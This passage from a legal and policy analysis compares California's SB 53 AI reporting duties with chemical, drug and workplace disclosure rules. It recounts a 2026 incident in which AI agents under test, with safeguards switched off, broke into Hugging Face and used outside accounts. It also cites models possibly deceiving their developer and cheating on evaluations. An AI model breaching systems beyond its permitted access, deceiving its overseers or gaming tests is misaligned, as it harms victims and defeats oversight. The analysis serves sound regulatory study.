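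| Toxics Release Inventory | Fact, often estimated | Past | The company, within the EPA's categories | Filed, then published by the EPA | None in the same section |
| Drug reaction report | Mostly fact | Past | The FDA | Filed, then partly published by the FDA | FDA approval of the drug |
| Injury log | Mostly fact | Past | OSHA | Kept at work; many employers also file, and OSHA publishes | Workplace safety rules |
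| AI safety framework | Plans and opinion | Mostly forecast | The developer | Published | The developer must follow it |
| AI release report | Basic facts, plus opinion on risk | Both | The statute for the facts, the developer for the risk | Published | The developer's framework |
| Internal-use risk summary | Mostly opinion | Forecast | The developer | Filed in confidence | The developer's framework |
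| Critical safety incident report | Mostly fact | Mostly past | The statute, with some judgment by the developer | Filed in confidence | No license |

The AI duties differ most from the older ones in who sets the method. Regulators set the weather conditions for a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, but SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The AI duties also involve more forecasting. The last two columns separate the groups less clearly. Both groups include published and restricted reports, and only drug makers need the government's approval to sell the product they report on.

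### The closest match and the weakest

A critical safety incident report most closely resembles a report of a harmful drug reaction. In both cases, a company that learns of a particular event has 15 days to report it to an agency, often before anyone has established the cause. The purpose is similar too. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, timely reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge.

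The reporting thresholds are very different, though. A single unexpected hospital stay is enough for a drug report. Three of SB 53's four incident categories require actual harm, and the fourth, deception by a model, requires evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe.

California's legislature chose this threshold late in the process. Another California State Assembly analysis (2025) lists amendments that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The same round of amendments required internal-use risk assessments to be filed confidentially instead of published. The difference from drug reporting is therefore largely a legislative choice, and a later legislature could reverse it without having to solve a scientific problem first.

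The small number of AI reports is harder to fix. The FDA can compare thousands of reports to see whether a reaction appears unusually often with one drug. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a state office would have to learn mainly from individual cases, and would need much more detail about each one than SB 53's "short and plain statement" provides.

The weakest match is between the assessments of catastrophic risk and the worst-case scenario for a chemical plant, even though both describe disasters that haven't happened. The EPA tells a plant to ignore how likely the accident is, and an inspector can repeat the calculation. A developer has to decide whether a risk is "material", which requires some view of its likelihood, and an outsider would need access to the model and the tests to check that decision. The assessment is more like the alternative scenario that a chemical plant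 chooses for itself, but the plant can still use established methods to calculate how far the gas would travel.

### The Hugging Face breach on four older forms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned this only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

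SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is less certain. It rules out the three categories that require harm, then tests the breach against the deception category. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was arguably not designed to provoke that behavior. But it would be hard to show that a breach with no physical injuries and limited financial harm demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

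The older forms would have captured more. The entries below use only published facts.

| Form | Entry for the breach | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Injury log | July 9–13, 2026, at Hugging Face. AI agents gained unauthorized access to five customer datasets and some source code. No physical injuries. | Whether the breach is one case or several |
| Adverse event report | Suspect products: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Event: unauthorized access to another company's systems. This report is not an admission that the products or OpenAI's safeguards were at fault, and OpenAI may deny that they were. | Whether the event is serious and unexpected, and when OpenAI discovered it |
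| Yearly inventory | Loss-of-control incidents, 2026 to November 16: 27 made public, more than 80 alleged. | What counts as an incident |
| Worst-case estimate | Agents in contact with one another: about 1,200. Time before anyone stops them: blank. Greatest possible damage: blank. | Nearly everything |

**The injury log** is the easiest to complete. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from those five days, so the dates and scale are fairly well documented. The log would not require OpenAI to say whether its precautions were adequate. OpenAI would have to decide how many entries to make, because by July 28 it had also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

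The deadline for an **adverse event report** depends on when the clock starts. If OpenAI discovered the event on July 21, a 15-day report would have been due by August 5, and the company gave public notice well before then. But Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. If that had been reportable and the clock had started on May 26, a report would have been due by June 10, four weeks before the activity at Hugging Face began. Nobody can say whether a state office would have acted on it in time, but the possibility is the best argument for making companies report near misses.

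The FDA treats a reaction as unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it. An AI model has no such label, though a release report could serve as one. OpenAI said the research model was an internal prototype it never intended to release, so SB 53 would not have required a report for it.

The no-admission clause would help OpenAI more on fault than on causation, since the company had already said that its models carried out the attack. On November 16, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI wrote in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The state's lawyers will probably quote that sentence, and other companies may conclude it is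 safer to write less. A clause modeled on the FDA's probably wouldn't protect a volunteered opinion like OpenAI's.

**The yearly inventory** exposes a disagreement about how to count incidents. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's response to the breach "extensive and transparent" and objected that the state had singled out one company over a problem that every major lab has found. An official definition of an incident would make it much easier to tell who is right.

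An inventory would also need to adjust for activity, such as hours of agent testing, just as injury rates adjust for hours worked. Otherwise it would mostly penalize companies that test a lot.

**The worst-case estimate** can't be completed. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. If those 700 carried out all 17,600 recorded actions, they averaged about 25 each, and at that rate all 1,200 would have carried out about 30,000. That total is almost useless for estimating harm, because reading a public file and deleting a hospital's records would each count as one action. There is no way to convert the activity of AI agents into damage comparable to the equation that converts the contents of a propane tank into a distance.

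OpenAI voluntarily published far more than any of these forms would require. It released a 37-page report in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the outside researchers covered only a limited period and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A company that volunteers information can choose which questions to leave out, and a required form would prevent that.

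### What an AI worst case would need

To write a worst-case duty for AI, a regulator would have to set most of the assumptions itself, as the EPA does. Some parts of such a duty already exist.

The state laws already contain possible endpoints: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These could serve roughly the same purpose as the 1 psi endpoint in the propane calculation. But they are high, and a regulator would probably want lower ones too, such as a hospital losing its computer systems for a day. Otherwise a developer could report only whether its model might cause a disaster that large, and that is the kind of harm with the least evidence.

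Companies also have some experience testing under suitable conditions. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards in the July test to find the limits of what its models could do. This resembles the EPA's rule that a plant can't count on automatic shutoff valves when estimating its worst case. However, no state requires developers to give their models the same tools, computing budget, time and number of agents. A company that tests one agent for an hour will usually find less danger than one that tests a thousand for a week.

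Reference scenarios are mostly missing. SB 53 names broad routes to catastrophe, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, but a usable scenario would need to be much more specific. For example, testers might give a model 72 hours in a simulated copy of a regional hospital network, with a fixed number of agents and no human help, and count how many essential systems stopped working. Regulators would need a different scenario for biological risks, and perhaps another for loss of control.

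The hardest part is estimating real harm from a test result. The EPA could use physics and the record of past explosions, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The tests are also less reliable than measurements of a propane tank because a model, unlike propane, can behave differently when it is being tested. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

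A more realistic duty would require developers to run a prescribed test under prescribed conditions and report the score, without estimating the harm. An inspector with access to the model could check a result such as "The model disabled 7 of 20 systems in the state's standard exercise" by running the exercise several times. Readers could not tell from the score how many people might die, and regulators would have to replace the exercise as models improved. But readers could use the score to compare two developers, which SB 53's risk summaries don't let them do.

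Such a duty would probably also be easier to defend as factual speech. But in the glyphosate decision, the Ninth Circuit thought that a set of true statements could still convey a disputed message about danger. A table of scores for a regulator would be less likely to do that than a label describing the model as dangerous.

### The argument for treating AI reports like the older ones

The case for resemblance can be set out in four steps:

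1. Frontier AI models are products that can cause physical harm.
2. The required reports describe that danger.
3. American law has long accepted such reports from other dangerous industries.
4. Courts should therefore accept them from AI developers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on something like the first step when he accused OpenAI of testing "a dangerous product" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The main objection is that a model's output may be speech. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and adjust a model's behavior. In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, FIRE accepts that toymakers can be responsible for choking hazards but sees a "clear difference between regulating physical hazards and suppressing speech". If a court agreed, it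 might treat a report on a model's dangers like the children's risk assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

The best reply is that agents breaking into a company's servers are not offering anyone an idea, and SB 53's categories for cyberattacks and loss of control mostly concern such actions. The objection is stronger for biological and chemical weapons, where a model could do harm just by answering a question. Even so, FIRE was criticizing a law that limits what chatbots can say to minors. SB 53 doesn't dictate what models say, although a developer may commit to blocking some answers in its own framework.

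The word "product" causes a separate problem for internal models. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that Judge Bernal treated California's training data summaries as commercial speech because they relate to an "actual or potential" transaction and help people compare models on the market. The internal-use summaries may have the weakest claim to be commercial speech because nobody can buy a research prototype, although they cover some of the most capable models and the public never sees them. A court could still uphold them by adopting Judge Koh's broader approach to government reports, which doesn't depend on a sale.

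The second step is vulnerable because the science of AI risk is unsettled. A risk assessment may describe the developer's beliefs about a danger more than the danger itself. Courts have blocked warnings because of scientific disagreement. In November, the Ninth Circuit objected to climate risk reports that, in the words of National Law Review, called for "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments". Assessments of catastrophic AI risk are clearly predictive and partly subjective.

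But they differ helpfully from the climate reports, because a developer assesses something it built and can test, while the climate law asked companies to predict outside events such as new legislation. Scientific uncertainty has not always led courts to reject a disclosure rule either. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that retailers warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court acknowledged disagreement over the danger of the radiation but did not think the rule made retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy". The later decisions on glyphosate and acrylamide make that case less reassuring. A developer's test results would be fairly safe under either line of cases, but its conclusion that a model poses no catastrophic risk would be much less safe.

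The third step leaves out that many of the older reports are part of a wider system of regulation. AI developers have no license that could be revoked, so their reporting duties may look like free-standing speech requirements rather than part of regulating an activity.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Toxics Release Inventory also has no conduct rule attached. SB 53 does have a conduct rule of sorts, since large developers must follow their own frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated this rule with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). But because developers write their own frameworks, the connection to regulated conduct is weaker than it is for a chemical plant.

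As for the last step, the older duties have long been accepted, but that acceptance is not a court ruling, and judges have praised the duties only in passing. The newer decisions on drug prices and companies' own emissions are more useful precedents because challengers made the free speech argument in those cases and have lost so far. These decisions give the most support to requiring the basic facts in an AI release report. They also support requiring incident reports, if a court treats a report about an accident as commercial speech or adopts the more lenient approach to government filings.

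### Proposals that borrow from other industries

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, and SB 53's findings cite it. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommends a system for reporting adverse events and points to industries where the government collects reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. Developers and the companies that use their models would report these events, and regulators could then look for patterns and decide whether existing laws were enough.

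The researchers had some evidence that developers would not disclose enough on their own. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 47 percent for transparency about risks and 31 percent for transparency about measures to reduce them. The researchers also anticipated the free speech problem, advising that courts are more likely to uphold required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" than those that are "highly subjective". SB 53's requirements are consistent with that advice for the basic facts in a release report, but largely not for risk assessments.

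The comparison with medicines on the market doesn't cover harm during internal testing. Bommasani and colleagues describe adverse event reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during an internal test. Safety reports from clinical trials would be a better model for that stage. Inside Global Tech (2025) notes that Bommasani and colleagues' report also raises concerns about defining an adverse event clearly and giving the government enough resources to monitor the reports.

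Arnold and Llerena address several of these gaps. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would require a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a high-risk field, or shows that a safeguard failed. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three grounds. A company in an emergency could file a simple notice first and a fuller account later, much as a drug company files a report and then follows up.

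They also want agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and investigate. Their questions for OpenAI include how it detected the breach, how quickly it told the victims, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. These are mostly factual, so answering them would add a lot of information with little extra legal risk. Another of their questions, whether the test environment was "adequately secured", would require a judgment and might be better left to an investigator.

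They warn that a company has a reason to make fewer or weaker risk assessments if it must report them but faces no minimum standard for making them. They suggest setting minimum requirements and allowing companies to combine or anonymize some reports. The EPA avoids this problem by requiring every covered plant to calculate a worst case.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This makes a challenge from OpenAI less likely, but it doesn't bind xAI or other companies. State officials have been more cautious. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for stolen passwords and routine fraud, but not for hundreds of agents attacking another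 company.

Other critics think reporting is too weak a response. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 makes companies describe their safety practices instead of proving that they work. The law doesn't define an adequate assessment or forbid a company to release a model that fails the company's own tests. The article compares the law to financial disclosures that did not prevent the 2008 crash, and jokes that the law would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created an appearance of oversight.

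The criticism of SB 53's lack of standards is persuasive. It is less fair to judge a reporting duty by whether it prevents disasters on its own. Drug reaction reports don't prevent injuries either until the FDA uses them to change a label or withdraw a drug. But California has no comparable agency for AI. The incident reports and internal-use summaries filed under SB 53 are also confidential, so they can't create public pressure as the Toxics Release Inventory does, and they may have very little effect unless officials act on them.

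Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar worry, which some scholars call "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They recommend deciding in advance how the government will analyze and use the information. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Illinois will require audits from 2028, though auditors will measure each company against a framework the company wrote itself.
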